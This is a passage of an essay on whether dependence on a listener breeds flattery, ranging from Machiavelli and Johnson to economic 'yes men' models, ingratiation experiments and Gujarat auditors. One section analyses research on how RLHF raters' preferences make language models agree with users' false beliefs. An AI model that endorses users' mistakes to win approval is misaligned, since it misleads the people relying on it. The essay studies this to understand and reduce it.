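These advisers depend on the prince as much as any flatterer does. In the preceding chapter, Machiavelli even advises the prince to keep a minister faithful by giving him so many honors and riches that he wants no more, and by making sure he sees that he cannot stand alone. On this view, a dependent gives his master whatever the master rewards, and flatters only because most masters reward flattery.

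The prince, however, has to recognize honest advice before he can reward it. *The Prince* concedes that a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice, unless he happens to hand all his affairs to one very prudent man, who would soon take the state from him. An adviser who gains by speaking freely could also learn to fake bluntness. Machiavelli knew the adviser's position from experience. He had lost his post when the Medici family returned to power in Florence in 1512, and he dedicated the book to one of them in the hope of getting work.

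### Johnson's patron and Smith's customers

Samuel Johnson's letter to his own patron, Lord Chesterfield, is the best-known attack on patronage in English. In 1747 Johnson had dedicated the plan of his English dictionary to Chesterfield, a famous supporter of young writers, who seems to have made a few token payments and then lost interest. When the dictionary was almost ready, Chesterfield praised it in two magazine articles. *Johnson's Letter to Chesterfield*, written in February 1755, rejected the praise. Johnson recalled waiting in Chesterfield's outer rooms seven years earlier and using up all the art of pleasing that an uncourtly scholar could have. He wrote that the help had been delayed "till I am known, and do not want it." In the dictionary he defined a patron as commonly a wretch "who supports with insolence, and is paid with flattery".

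Johnson's letter to Chesterfield is similar evidence to al-Mutanabbi's change of tone. Johnson tried to please Chesterfield while he hoped for money and stopped when he no longer needed it. Like al-Mutanabbi, he was also angry. Chesterfield took the letter fairly calmly, and for years he kept it and showed it to visitors.

Johnson had explained in a 1751 essay how a dependent comes to flatter. Where some people own much more than others, a poor man who cannot make himself necessary to a rich one tries to make himself agreeable. He soon finds that people do not much enjoy a companion who does not make them fonder of themselves. He can begin with true praise, since most rich men have some real advantage to mention. But people think themselves better than they are, and a patron used to praise keeps wanting more. If the dependent says only what the patron deserves to hear, a rival willing to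 go further will replace him.

This is the most complete version of the claim so far, because it includes both dependence and Plutarch's self-love and adds competition. A dependent with no rivals might stay honest for much longer, because his patron would have no better flatterer to turn to. Johnson also supports the claim by observing that wicked men have always found people to praise them, except when they were too poor or too stingy to pay. But he describes another group around every great man who are hardly lying, because they are so proud to know him that they adopt his opinions and persuade themselves to admire him.

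Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), compared flattery with trade. A puppy fawns on its mother, and a spaniel tries to catch its master's eye at dinner, because an animal has no other way to persuade. People do the same when they have nothing else to offer, and try to win goodwill by "every servile and fawning attention". But a person in a large society needs the help of too many strangers to charm them all. He does better to offer them something they want in exchange, as a customer does when he pays the butcher, because then he doesn't have to flatter them.

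Smith returned to the subject in the third book, *Of the Different Progress of Opulence in Different Nations*, arguing that commerce had freed country people from servile dependency on their superiors. A medieval lord could spend his income only by feeding tenants and retainers, who then obeyed him. Once he could buy luxuries, he dismissed the retainers. His spending now helped to support many craftsmen, but each had hundreds or thousands of other customers. A craftsman with a thousand equal customers loses only a tenth of one percent of his income if one leaves, so he can risk offending a few, while a man who loses his only patron loses his whole income.

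Ibn Khaldun was less hopeful about trade than Smith. He thought merchants needed a powerful protector, or at least a willingness to quarrel, because traders cheat and judges give little help to a man without influence. A merchant who relies on a protector still has to flatter him, even if he has plenty of customers. So Smith's argument seems to depend on fair courts as well as markets.

In The Theory of Moral Sentiments, Adam Smith said that people in ordinary trades and professions depend on the good opinion of their neighbors and equals, which usually makes them behave better. In a royal court, he said, success depends on the whims of proud and ignorant superiors, and flattery often counts for more than ability. Both groups depend on approval, so the difference must come from who approves and how much they know. Smith also thought that most people admire the rich and powerful even when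 they don't hope to gain from it. If he was right, some of what looks like flattery of the powerful would continue even if no one depended on them.

### Wollstonecraft on wives, officers and curates

Mary Wollstonecraft also used the image of a spaniel in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). English law at the time gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, and women could enter few respectable occupations. Wollstonecraft thought wives who depended completely on their husbands would become cunning and selfish, and that a man who enjoyed spaniel-like affection from his wife had poor taste.

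The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau had written that nature made women to please men. Wollstonecraft replied that women tried to please men because of their upbringing and situation. Girls learned from their mothers that softness, outward obedience and a little cunning would win them a man's protection. Her best evidence that sex was not the cause is that men acted the same way under superiors. Army officers, she observed, cared as much about their appearance, dancing and pleasing company as the women everyone called frivolous. A poor curate had to defer to the opinions of the rector or patron who could promote him.

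The comparison is loose. Wollstonecraft chose the examples herself, and the army may have attracted men who already liked dancing. But she also said what should change if she was right. Women could practice medicine, manage farms or keep shops, and their earnings would make them independent. A wife with an income should then flatter her husband less than a similar wife without one. Lucian never made this comparison for his scholar.

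She also noticed that stronger people sometimes flattered weaker ones. Men constantly gave women small compliments, which she thought degraded women and confirmed men's superiority. These men did not need the women's money or influence. They may have wanted affection, and a defender of the claim could count that as a reward. But praise can also be an easy way to keep a subordinate content, and a husband who used it that way would be flattering from a position of power.

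### Power that nobody uses

Johnson's dependents want money or a post. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), and the historian Quentin Skinner, in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), argue that people may also flatter someone who has never rewarded or punished them, because he has the power to do so. Both revived an old view of freedom, which Pettit calls freedom as non-domination. On this view, a person is dominated if someone else can interfere in his choices at will, even if they never do.

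Pettit and Skinner's standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do nearly everything he likes. They say he isn't free at all, because everything he does depends on the master's good mood, though he would be almost free if freedom only meant that nobody interferes. He has to watch that mood, be careful what he says and stay in favor. Skinner traces the idea from Roman law, which defined a slave as someone in another's power, to seventeenth-century English writers who thought that subjects of an unchecked king would become servile. In a later book, Pettit used the example of Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879). Her husband adores her and gives her most of what she asks for, and she gets it by playing the "squirrel" and "skylark" he calls her.

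In a 2011 article, Pettit used flattery to argue that freedom requires more than the absence of obstacles. He began with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's point about a prisoner who wants to leave but cannot. If freedom meant getting what one wants, the prisoner could free himself by learning to want to stay. Berlin found that absurd, so he required that the door be open whether or not the prisoner wants to use it. Pettit then supposed that the prisoner charms the guard into leaving the door open. If freedom meant only that nobody stands in the way, the prisoner would have freed himself by flattery. Pettit thought this equally absurd, since the guard can still shut the door whenever he pleases. He concluded that a free person needs protection that doesn't depend on the guard's goodwill.

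Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter disagreed. They define freedom by what other people prevent or would prevent. Kramer imagined a gentle giant who lives near a village and could easily enslave the villagers, but wants only to be left alone. Kramer saw no reason to call the villagers unfree if it is practically certain that the giant will never interfere. Carter pointed out that this older view can already explain what is wrong with having to flatter. A servant who must flatter to avoid punishment cannot both speak frankly and go unpunished, so he has lost that combination of options.

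The dispute is about freedom, but Kramer's giant also matters for flattery. If the villagers are sure he won't use his power over them, they have little reason to praise his singing. People may flatter because they expect that power could be used, and this expectation is usually high under a real master and close to zero under the giant. Pettit and Skinner can reply that nobody is ever that sure of a real master. One could test their view on flattery by comparing servants who had equally kind masters but different legal protection, to see whether the unprotected servants praised their masters more. The historical writers they draw on assert that they would, but do not make the comparison.

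### Officials who contradicted the emperor

China had a long tradition of remonstrance, in which officials told a ruler he was wrong even though they depended on him for their rank and salaries, and often for their lives. Confucian teaching made criticism part of loyalty. According to the *Classic of Filial Piety*, an emperor with seven ministers who argued with him would keep his empire even if he governed badly.

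The most famous of these critics was Wei Zheng, who served Taizong, the second emperor of the Tang dynasty. In 626 Taizong killed his elder brother, the crown prince, and took power. Wei Zheng had worked for the brother and had urged him to act against Taizong first. When Taizong demanded an explanation, Wei Zheng reportedly answered that if the crown prince had listened, he would still be alive. Taizong gave him a post, and over the next seventeen years Wei Zheng criticized him on some two hundred matters. He refused to sign an order conscripting boys below the usual age, and he opposed an expensive journey to perform sacrifices on a sacred mountain. In one story, Taizong was playing with a falcon and hid it inside his robe when he saw Wei Zheng coming, but Wei Zheng talked for so long that the bird suffocated.

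Part of the explanation is that Taizong wanted criticism. He had seen the previous dynasty collapse under an emperor who punished his critics, and he rewarded Wei Zheng with silk and promotions. Machiavelli would have recognized this arrangement and understood the choice of adviser, since he observed that princes often got more loyal service from men they had once distrusted, who had a bad impression to undo. If this were the full explanation, Wei Zheng's frankness would fit the claim, since Taizong rewarded it.

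The government also gave Wei Zheng some protection. The Tang state employed officials whose duty was to remonstrate with the emperor, and he held one of these posts early in the reign, which gave him a respectable reason to object. Orders needed signatures, so he could delay one by refusing to sign. None of this could have stopped an emperor determined to kill him, and Wei Zheng seems to have known it. He asked Taizong to let him be a good minister rather than a loyal one, because the loyal ministers of legend had died for their advice.

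Besides the emperor, Wei Zheng had an audience of officials, who admired men who criticized the emperor, and historians, who recorded them. After Wei Zheng died in 643, Taizong heard that he had shown copies of his criticisms to a court historian. Partly for this reason, the emperor had the memorial stone over Wei Zheng's grave pulled down. Two years later, after a failed war in Korea, Taizong said that Wei Zheng would have stopped him, and put the stone back up. A minister who cares what historians will write wants something the emperor does not control, although the emperor can still punish him for it.

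Hai Rui is a harder case for the claim because his emperor did not want criticism. In 1566 this minor official told the Jiajing emperor that he was neglecting the government for religious rituals and the pursuit of immortality. He is said to have bought his own coffin beforehand. The emperor imprisoned him, and he got out only when the emperor died. Hai Rui was frank with a ruler who could have killed him, so dependence does not always produce flattery. Few officials behaved as he did, which is largely why people remember him.

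Chinese histories probably make remonstrance look more common than it was. They were written by officials, who had reason to praise brave officials, and much of what we know about Wei Zheng comes from a book compiled in the eighth century to instruct later emperors. By contrast, Han Fei, a philosopher of the third century BC, advised anyone who wanted to persuade a ruler to find out what the ruler was proud of and praise it, and to play down whatever shamed him.

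### From one patron to many

Historians have treated Johnson's letter as the end of literary patronage, though Jack Lynch, who edited it, cautions that the change took longer. Booksellers had paid Johnson while he compiled the dictionary, and they depended on what readers would buy. Johnson understood this dependence on the public. In 1747 he wrote a prologue for the Drury Lane theater in which the actors admit that the public makes their rules, because they have to please it to earn a living.

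A writer with Smith's thousand customers doesn't depend on any one of them, but he still depends on them as a group. If they want different things, he can annoy some and keep the rest. But if they share a belief and dislike hearing it questioned, he can lose them all at once, as he could lose a patron. He no longer has to praise a patron's verses, but he may lose sales if he tells his readers that their country is in the wrong. Flattery would then become less personal and harder to notice, since readers don't feel complimented when a book agrees with what they all already think. The same reasoning applies to a company that sells an AI model to millions of users.

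Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought that a majority could be touchier than a king. He wrote that Molière had mocked courtiers in plays performed before the court of Louis XIV, but that American authors could not tease the American public that way. He was too pessimistic. Mark Twain later sold many books that made fun of Americans, perhaps because each reader could assume that Twain meant the others. A crowd also enjoys hearing its enemies and rulers criticized, so a writer can sound fearless while telling his readers what they want to hear.

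Politicians who depend on crowds have long had the same reputation. Aristotle compared the demagogue, who wins power by pleasing the people, to the flatterer of a tyrant. In the *Federalist Papers*, essays defending the proposed American constitution, Alexander Hamilton warned in 1787 that most men who destroyed republics had begun by courting the people.

Thucydides, a historian of the fifth century BC, compared Pericles with the leaders who followed him in Athens. Pericles could contradict the assembly and even anger it, because his reputation was secure and he had not gained his power by flattery. He still needed its support, and the citizens once fined him before electing him again. His successors were more evenly matched, and each wanted to be first, so they let the people's wishes decide policy. Each had rivals who were ready to promise more, and Johnson thought the same kind of rivalry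 pushed a patron's dependents from true praise into false. But Thucydides admired Pericles and was exiled under the later leaders, so he had personal reasons to think badly of them.

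## Formal models of a speaker who is judged by the listener

Lucian's patron wanted praise for his verses, and Johnson thought that a poor companion had to make a rich man more pleased with himself. Economists have modeled how dependence can lead to flattery without assuming that the listener is vain. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) describes workers who conform to their supervisor's opinion, although the firm would do better if they told the truth. They conform because their pay depends on his judgment of their work, and he has little except his own opinion to judge it by.

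### A boss who cannot check the answer

The economist Robin Hanson gives a simple account of the model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for one part of a design. He has a rough estimate, and a worker can find a better one by working harder. If nobody will ever learn anything more about the number, the boss can reward the worker only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. With several workers, he can also reward each of them for coming close to the others.

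Paying a worker to match his boss's rough estimate encourages careful, honest work as long as the boss keeps the estimate secret. Suppose both are estimating the right thickness for a steel bracket, in millimeters. The boss's estimates are typically off by 3, a careful worker's by 2 and a careless worker's by 4. The worker gets a bonus of $100 minus the square of the difference between his figure and the boss's. If their errors are independent, the average squared difference is the sum of the squares of their typical errors, so a careful worker loses 4 + 9 = 13 dollars on average and a careless one loses 16 + 9 = 25. Careful work therefore earns $12 more. A worker who doesn't know the boss's estimate also has no reason to lie, because his own finding is his best guess at what the boss thinks.

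Now suppose his evidence points to 10 and he hears that the boss thinks 6. If he reports 10, the difference is 4 and he gets $84. If he reports 6, he gets $100. He could have gotten that $100 without looking at any evidence, so the bonus no longer gives him a reason to work carefully either. A worker who has heard only a rumor of the boss's figure moves his report part of the way toward it. If he trusts the rumor as much as his own evidence as a guide to the boss's figure, he reports 8.

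This hurts the boss too. If he had heard an honest 10, he could have averaged it with his own 6, giving more weight to the more reliable figure, and reached about 8.8. Instead, he hears an estimate that matches his own and becomes more confident in the less reliable 6.

The incentive disappears if the boss later learns the truth and bases the worker's pay on it. Suppose that after a year of use the firm knows how thick the bracket should have been, and the bonus is $100 minus the square of the worker's actual error.

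| Worker's report | Bonus if the boss compares it with his own 6 | Expected bonus if the boss compares it with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $100 | $90 |
| 8.8 | $92 | $97 |
| 10 | $84 | $96 |

The worker now does worst by repeating the boss's figure. He still does slightly better by moving toward it than by ignoring it, because the boss's opinion is some evidence about the bracket.

Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, reached a similar result for workers who compete for a promotion. In their model, workers agree too much with a supervisor when his prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. They suggest that the firm might offer the winner a bigger raise or have a committee judge the workers. Johnson thought that competition pushed dependents into worse flattery, which would make a bigger raise an odd remedy, but his dependents competed in giving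 praise, which no later event could prove wrong.

A firm that never learns the truth has fewer options. Prendergast argued that it may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. A fixed salary removes the reward for agreeing with the boss, but also the reward for working hard. Prendergast also expected bosses in such firms to make more decisions themselves, presumably because workers who repeat the boss's opinion are of little use as advisers.

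Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied by showing that the right contract can get both effort and honesty from a worker. Roughly, the boss could ask the worker what he found and what he has heard about the boss's view, use both answers to make the best prediction of the boss's own estimate, and pay the worker according to how close the prediction comes. The worker would lose nothing by reporting his finding truthfully, and a better finding would still improve the prediction. This scheme fails if the worker knows exactly what the boss thinks, because his own evidence then adds nothing to the prediction. Dependence on a listener's judgment therefore seems to produce yes men under ordinary contracts, but not under every possible contract.

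### Bosses who announce their views

Hanson admired the model but thought it missed something about real yes-men. In the model, the boss should hide his estimate until the last moment, since he cannot pay the workers to make an effort once they know it. He should also stop them from discussing their estimates, unless teamwork is worth more. But real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear and encourage their subordinates to talk to one another.

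One of Hanson's explanations is that a boss has to show dominance and prove that he has his subordinates' full cooperation. Another is that most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them in the same way. A boss whose subordinates all disagree with him looks incompetent to the person above, so he makes sure they know what he thinks. Demanding agreement too openly would also look incompetent, so he pretends to welcome independent opinions while quietly suppressing them. The higher boss could probably see through this but may prefer not to, since he may have hired the lower boss himself and has his own superiors to impress. Hanson extends the argument to chief executives, who have to keep up appearances for investors, customers and suppliers.

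A separate model gives some support for this. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel considered how firms deal with supervisors who reward their favorites. They warned that checking the supervisors' decisions directly can itself create yes men.

Hanson's explanation applies the dependence claim to the boss as well as the worker. Plutarch's explanation is simpler. A boss who loves himself likes to hear his opinions confirmed, and nobody can confirm an opinion he has kept secret. One reader who commented on Hanson's post suggested something similar, that the boss might be the audience for his own show of dominance. Another doubted that yes-men were common at all, because disagreeing with management was more fashionable where he had worked. Nobody in the exchange had data, and the two explanations are compatible. But they lead to different predictions about a boss with no superiors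 and no investors, such as the sole owner of a shop. He should have little use for yes-men on Hanson's account, apart from the show of dominance, but plenty on Plutarch's.

### How training turns a preference into behavior

Like the boss in Prendergast's model, the people who rate a language model's answers cannot always check them, so they judge them partly by what they already believe or like. Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when RLHF uses these judgments to train a model.

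The analysis considers a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, and divides the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. For example, a user might ask whether muscle can turn into fat and add that he thinks so but isn't sure. The model before reinforcement learning is better called the "starting model" than the "base model", because it has usually already been trained on example answers. It gives each possible answer with some probability. The reward gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by its probability under the starting model.

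If reinforcement learning finds the best possible balance between high scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result has an exact form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(*βr*) / *Z*

Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of optimization, which is high when the penalty for drifting is low. *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The effect of training on an answer's frequency therefore grows exponentially with the answer's score.

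Suppose raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 62 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard reward model, converts this rate into a score difference by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, and ln(0.62/0.38) is about 0.5. For simplicity, assume every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Training with an optimization strength of 2 then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7. A model that agreed 30 percent of the time before training had odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. After training, its odds are about 1.16, so it agrees about 54 percent of the time.

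A fairly mild preference among raters has turned a model that usually corrected this error into one that usually endorses it. At strength 4, the model would agree about 76 percent of the time. If raters had instead chosen the agreeing answer in only 38 percent of pairs, training at strength 2 would have cut agreement from 30 percent to about 14 percent. With the original rater preference and strength 2, a model that started out agreeing 1 percent of the time would reach only 2.7 percent.

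Real answers within each group have different scores, and the exact condition allows for this. For each group, take the average of e^(*βr*), again counting each answer as often as the starting model gives it. Call the averages *M*(agree) and *M*(correct), and let *p* be the starting rate of agreement. Then

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*) × [*M*(agree) − *M*(correct)] / *Z*

so agreement rises exactly when *M*(agree) is larger. When optimization is weak, this usually comes down to whether the reward gap is positive. When it is strong, the few best answers in each group count for much more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, a superb one, scores 3. The reward gap favors agreement, 1 to 0.3. At strength 0.5, agreement rises from 30 percent to about 34. At strength 2 it falls to about 7, because training has found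 the superb corrections and made them common. More optimization therefore does not always mean more flattery, even when the average reward favors it.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the reward gap, since comparing two agreeing answers doesn't show which group is better. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log odds over these mixed pairs. They prove that if the raters' choices fit the reward model's formula, the reward gap is positive exactly when this bias is positive.

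Training can make a model agree less even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 62 percent of the time, and the tenth is so crude that it wins only one time in 200. Agreeing answers then win about 56 percent of their comparisons with corrections, yet their average log odds are slightly negative because the formula assigns the crude ones a very low score. Weak training would therefore make the model agree a little less, while strong training would remove the crude flattery, keep the rest, and make the model agree more.

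The proof also assumes that a single score per answer can explain raters' choices. Real choices may not fit this assumption, as when people prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' bias favors agreement but the reward model's gap favors correction. They show that the gap still favors the same side as the bias if the bias is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

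Other research suggests that inconsistent ratings are a practical problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often rate answers without a settled opinion and form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets, they found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so it did not average out. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. These were judgments of harm, so they do not show how reliably people prefer agreement. But a rater with no opinion might well follow the user's, and a reward model would treat that as a preference.

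Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement with a false belief. A rater may know that the user is wrong but choose the answer that seems kinder or spares the user embarrassment. Or the rater may share the user's mistake, so the agreeing answer looks correct to him. A rater who shares the mistake is like Prendergast's boss, who wants the truth but rewards agreement with his own opinion.

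### Tests on existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often the gap favors agreement in practice. They took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. They scored the answers with three public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

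Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrective ones on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Since corrective answers scored higher on most prompts, the people who rated answers for these reward models evidently valued accuracy much of the time, which fits the finding that InstructGPT became more truthful on some tasks.

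The exact percentage is uncertain. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the reward models may have scored responses higher for that style rather than for agreeing with the user. Some of the questions also have no false answer to agree with. For example, one question is "What is your favorite color?", and the user suggests blue.

Next they tested whether the sign of the gap predicts which way behavior changes. They had a model that had not yet gone through RLHF write several answers to each prompt, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, without any further training. Choosing from more answers increases the pressure to score well. As the number of answers grew, the chosen ones became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favored agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favored correction.

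Part of this result was nearly guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. It could still have failed, because the gap came from answers that another model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, while the new answers were written without such instructions. Shapira and colleagues also found that a later version of the model, which had gone through reinforcement learning, was more sycophantic overall. This fits their account, though the comparison does not isolate which part of the training was responsible. The increase is also a little surprising if the reward favors correction on most prompts. The gaps that favor agreement may have been larger, or the reward used in that training may have been more biased than the ones they measured.

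### When the user is also the rater

If raters favor agreement because they share the user's mistake, users should favor it more than strangers do, since a stranger may not hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

Suppose people who hold a certain false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80 percent of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30 percent of the time. The starting model agrees with the belief 30 percent of the time, and the optimization strength is again 2.

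| Who rates the answers | Share choosing agreement | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who stated the belief | 80% | +1.39 | 87% |
| Strangers, 90% of whom hold it | 75% | +1.10 | 79% |
| Strangers, 20% of whom hold it | 40% | −0.41 | 16% |

With these numbers, having strangers do the rating makes little difference when nearly everyone holds the belief, but it reverses the effect of training when few people hold it.

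This is a formal version of the dependence claim. The user is the listener, and his rating is the favor the speaker needs. The conjecture compares a speaker rewarded by the listener with one rewarded by somebody else, and keeps everything else the same.

But in this conjecture the user rewards agreement because he thinks it is true, which is not the usual explanation. He need not be vain, and he enjoys agreement no more than a stranger would. Plutarch would also have expected a man to rate agreement with his own opinion above agreement with the same opinion when a stranger states it. Adding a third group of raters, strangers who hold the user's belief, could separate the two explanations. If they choose the agreeing answer as often as the users do, shared error explains the difference. If the users choose it more often, self-love or something like it is also at work. The distinction matters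 most for praise. A stranger has no prior opinion of the user's poem, so if poets reward praise of their own poems more than other raters do, shared belief is a poor explanation unless those raters also happen to think the poems good.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the conjecture. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) builds on the formal analysis but examines a different question, whether strain and fatigue change what raters reward regardless of whether an answer agrees with the user. The closest evidence is the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena voters. That preference is in the direction the conjecture predicts, but the comparison behind it is too loose to settle whether the conjecture is true.

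A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could collect prompts from people who hold a mistaken belief, generate pairs of answers, and have both the people who wrote the prompts and randomly chosen strangers rate them. They could then train two copies of a model, one on each set of ratings. Comparing the ratings alone would take less work and would show whether the bias differs, but training the copies would also show whether the difference is large enough to affect a model's behavior.

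### What the models assume about motive

Prendergast's worker has an ordinary motive. He wants the bonus and would rather not work for it, and he writes 6 although he knows that his evidence points to 10. Shapira and colleagues assume no such motive. In their analysis, answers that score well become more common, much as a king can fill his court with flatterers by selection alone. The result therefore holds whether or not a language model has aims.

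In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) take a position between these two. Their speaker has beliefs and chooses the answer that seems best to it, but cannot tell approval from accuracy. When agreement earns approval, the speaker concludes that agreement was correct and agrees again, which brings more feedback consistent with the mistake. Plato's keeper, who used "good" for whatever pleased his animal, made the same mistake. Xu and colleagues find that such a speaker either settles into flattery or keeps switching between flattery and honesty, depending on the rewards.

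They also tested six families of language models and concluded that good behavior appears only within narrow ranges of rewards. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a small change in the reward gap always produces a small change in agreement. The difference matters to developers because a slightly less biased reward gives a slightly more honest model under the formula, but may give no improvement at all if good behavior is confined to narrow ranges.

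All of these models leave out much of what the older writers described. Prendergast's model covers reports that matter to a decision, not compliments on the boss's taste. His worker, at least in Hanson's summary, cares only about pay and effort. Wei Zheng also cared about what historians would write, and a worker with professional pride might report 10 and accept the $84. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and perfectly efficient training, and they classify every answer as either agreement or correction. A chatbot that praises the user's question and then corrects him flatters him in the ordinary sense, but their model would count its answer as a correction.

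Their analysis does capture something Hanson found missing from Prendergast's. Their user states his opinion before asking for an answer, as real bosses do, so the speaker never has to find out what the listener thinks. In Prendergast's terms, a user who wants an independent answer should keep his view to himself until he has heard the answer.

The models also differ on what happens when the rewards stop. Prendergast's worker would have no reason to hide his 10 once the bonus ended, much as al-Mutanabbi stopped praising Kafur after giving up hope of a governorship. A language model would keep agreeing as often as it had learned to in training, even after scoring ended, until someone retrained it or gave it different instructions.

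## Studies of people whose reward depends on the person they report to

Prendergast's worker repeats his boss's figure because the boss sets his pay. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Edward E. Jones began testing whether real people behave this way, with students as the subordinates. He studied what he called ingratiation, or trying to make someone like you, usually in the hope of getting something from them. Ingratiation includes flattery, such as agreement and compliments, but also favors and self-promotion.

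### Students and their supervisors

In a 1963 experiment, Jones and two colleagues had junior and senior trainees in a university naval officer program exchange written opinions. On naval subjects, the juniors moved toward the seniors' opinions more than the seniors moved toward theirs. The juniors may have wanted to please, but they may also have assumed that the seniors knew more about the navy.

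Jones, Kenneth Gergen, Peter Gumpert and John Thibaut avoided this problem in a 1965 experiment by varying the listener's power. Students worked on problems with no obvious right answer while a supervisor evaluated them. Some learned that he would decide for himself which answers were right, so a good impression might raise their scores. Others learned that he had settled the right answers beforehand, so a good impression could not affect their scores. The researchers also described him either as valuing getting along with people or as caring mainly about productivity. The students then saw his opinions on various subjects and gave their own.

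Students agreed with the supervisor most when he could still decide their scores and also valued getting along. When he cared mainly about productivity, his power over their scores did not have the same effect. Students who depended on him therefore also had to believe that he would reward agreement. They risked only points in an experiment, much less than Lucian's scholar, who could lose his home.

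Jones also had a theory of when people ingratiate themselves, which Tulips (1977) summarizes in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*. People do it more when they want the benefit badly, when few others could provide it, when they expect to succeed and when they can see the behavior as legitimate. Tulips gives the example of a suitor considering whether a woman is the only one for him or one of several. Similarly, Smith's craftsman could be frank because he had a thousand customers and did not depend on any one of them. But Jones saw that a listener is quicker to suspect compliments from someone he knows needs him, so the people with the most reason to flatter may be the least likely to succeed.

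Subordinates also seem to pay closer attention to what a situation calls for. Gergen and Taylor (1969), in *Social Expectancy And Self-Presentation In A Status Hierarchy*, gave students high or low status and told them that the aim was either productivity or solidarity. When students knew nothing of their partner's expectations, those with low status described themselves more favorably if the aim was productivity and more modestly if it was solidarity, while those with high status did not adjust their descriptions. The study measured self-presentation rather than praise, but the low-status students' behavior resembles that of Lucian's scholar, who dressed in his patron's favorite colors.

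### When chance decides the pay

*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) reports a later laboratory experiment in which each manager had three workers. Everyone first gave opinions on four topics concerning artistic taste and public policy. The workers then did a task, and the manager, who could see both their results and their opinions, gave one of them a high payment and the others a low one. In one version, workers could revise their opinions after learning the manager's and before the manager saw theirs. In another, they could do the same, but a lottery decided the payments.

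Most workers changed an opinion after learning the manager's. Some did so even when chance decided the pay, apparently because they liked to conform, but most of the conformity was strategic. Workers who had done badly at the task moved further toward the manager's opinion, perhaps to make up for their results. Those who cared more about an opinion moved less. Workers also moved further on hotly debated policy questions, and Robin and colleagues suggest they wanted to avoid punishment for open disagreement as well as win the higher payment.

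The managers gave workers some reason to conform. Most rewarded the best performer, but a significant number favored workers who shared their opinions, even though a worker's taste in art did not affect the manager's pay. This fits Plutarch's view that people welcome anyone who confirms their own judgment. When managers knew that workers could have changed their opinions, they gave agreement less weight but did not ignore it.

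Robin and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce this behavior. Workers did it less when they had to pay to change an opinion. When the researchers tied managers' pay to the workers' output, the managers put more weight on performance, but the workers went on adjusting their opinions as before. The workers may have guessed correctly that agreeing still helped them, since even these managers still favored people who shared their views.

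*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon's meta-analysis of many studies, found that ingratiation has a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a clearly larger one on how much people like the ingratiator. The effect also varied with the tactic, how obvious it was, and whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker. The psychologist Roos Vonk argued in 2002 that flattery works on its targets because they want to believe the praise. These results help explain why people who depend on someone's favor would flatter that person, but they do not show that becoming dependent makes people start flattering.

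### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from factory audits. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The factories chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, less than taking all the readings would usually have cost, so auditors must have skipped some.

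*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of new auditing rules, run with the state's pollution regulator at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers applied the new rules to about half of the factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

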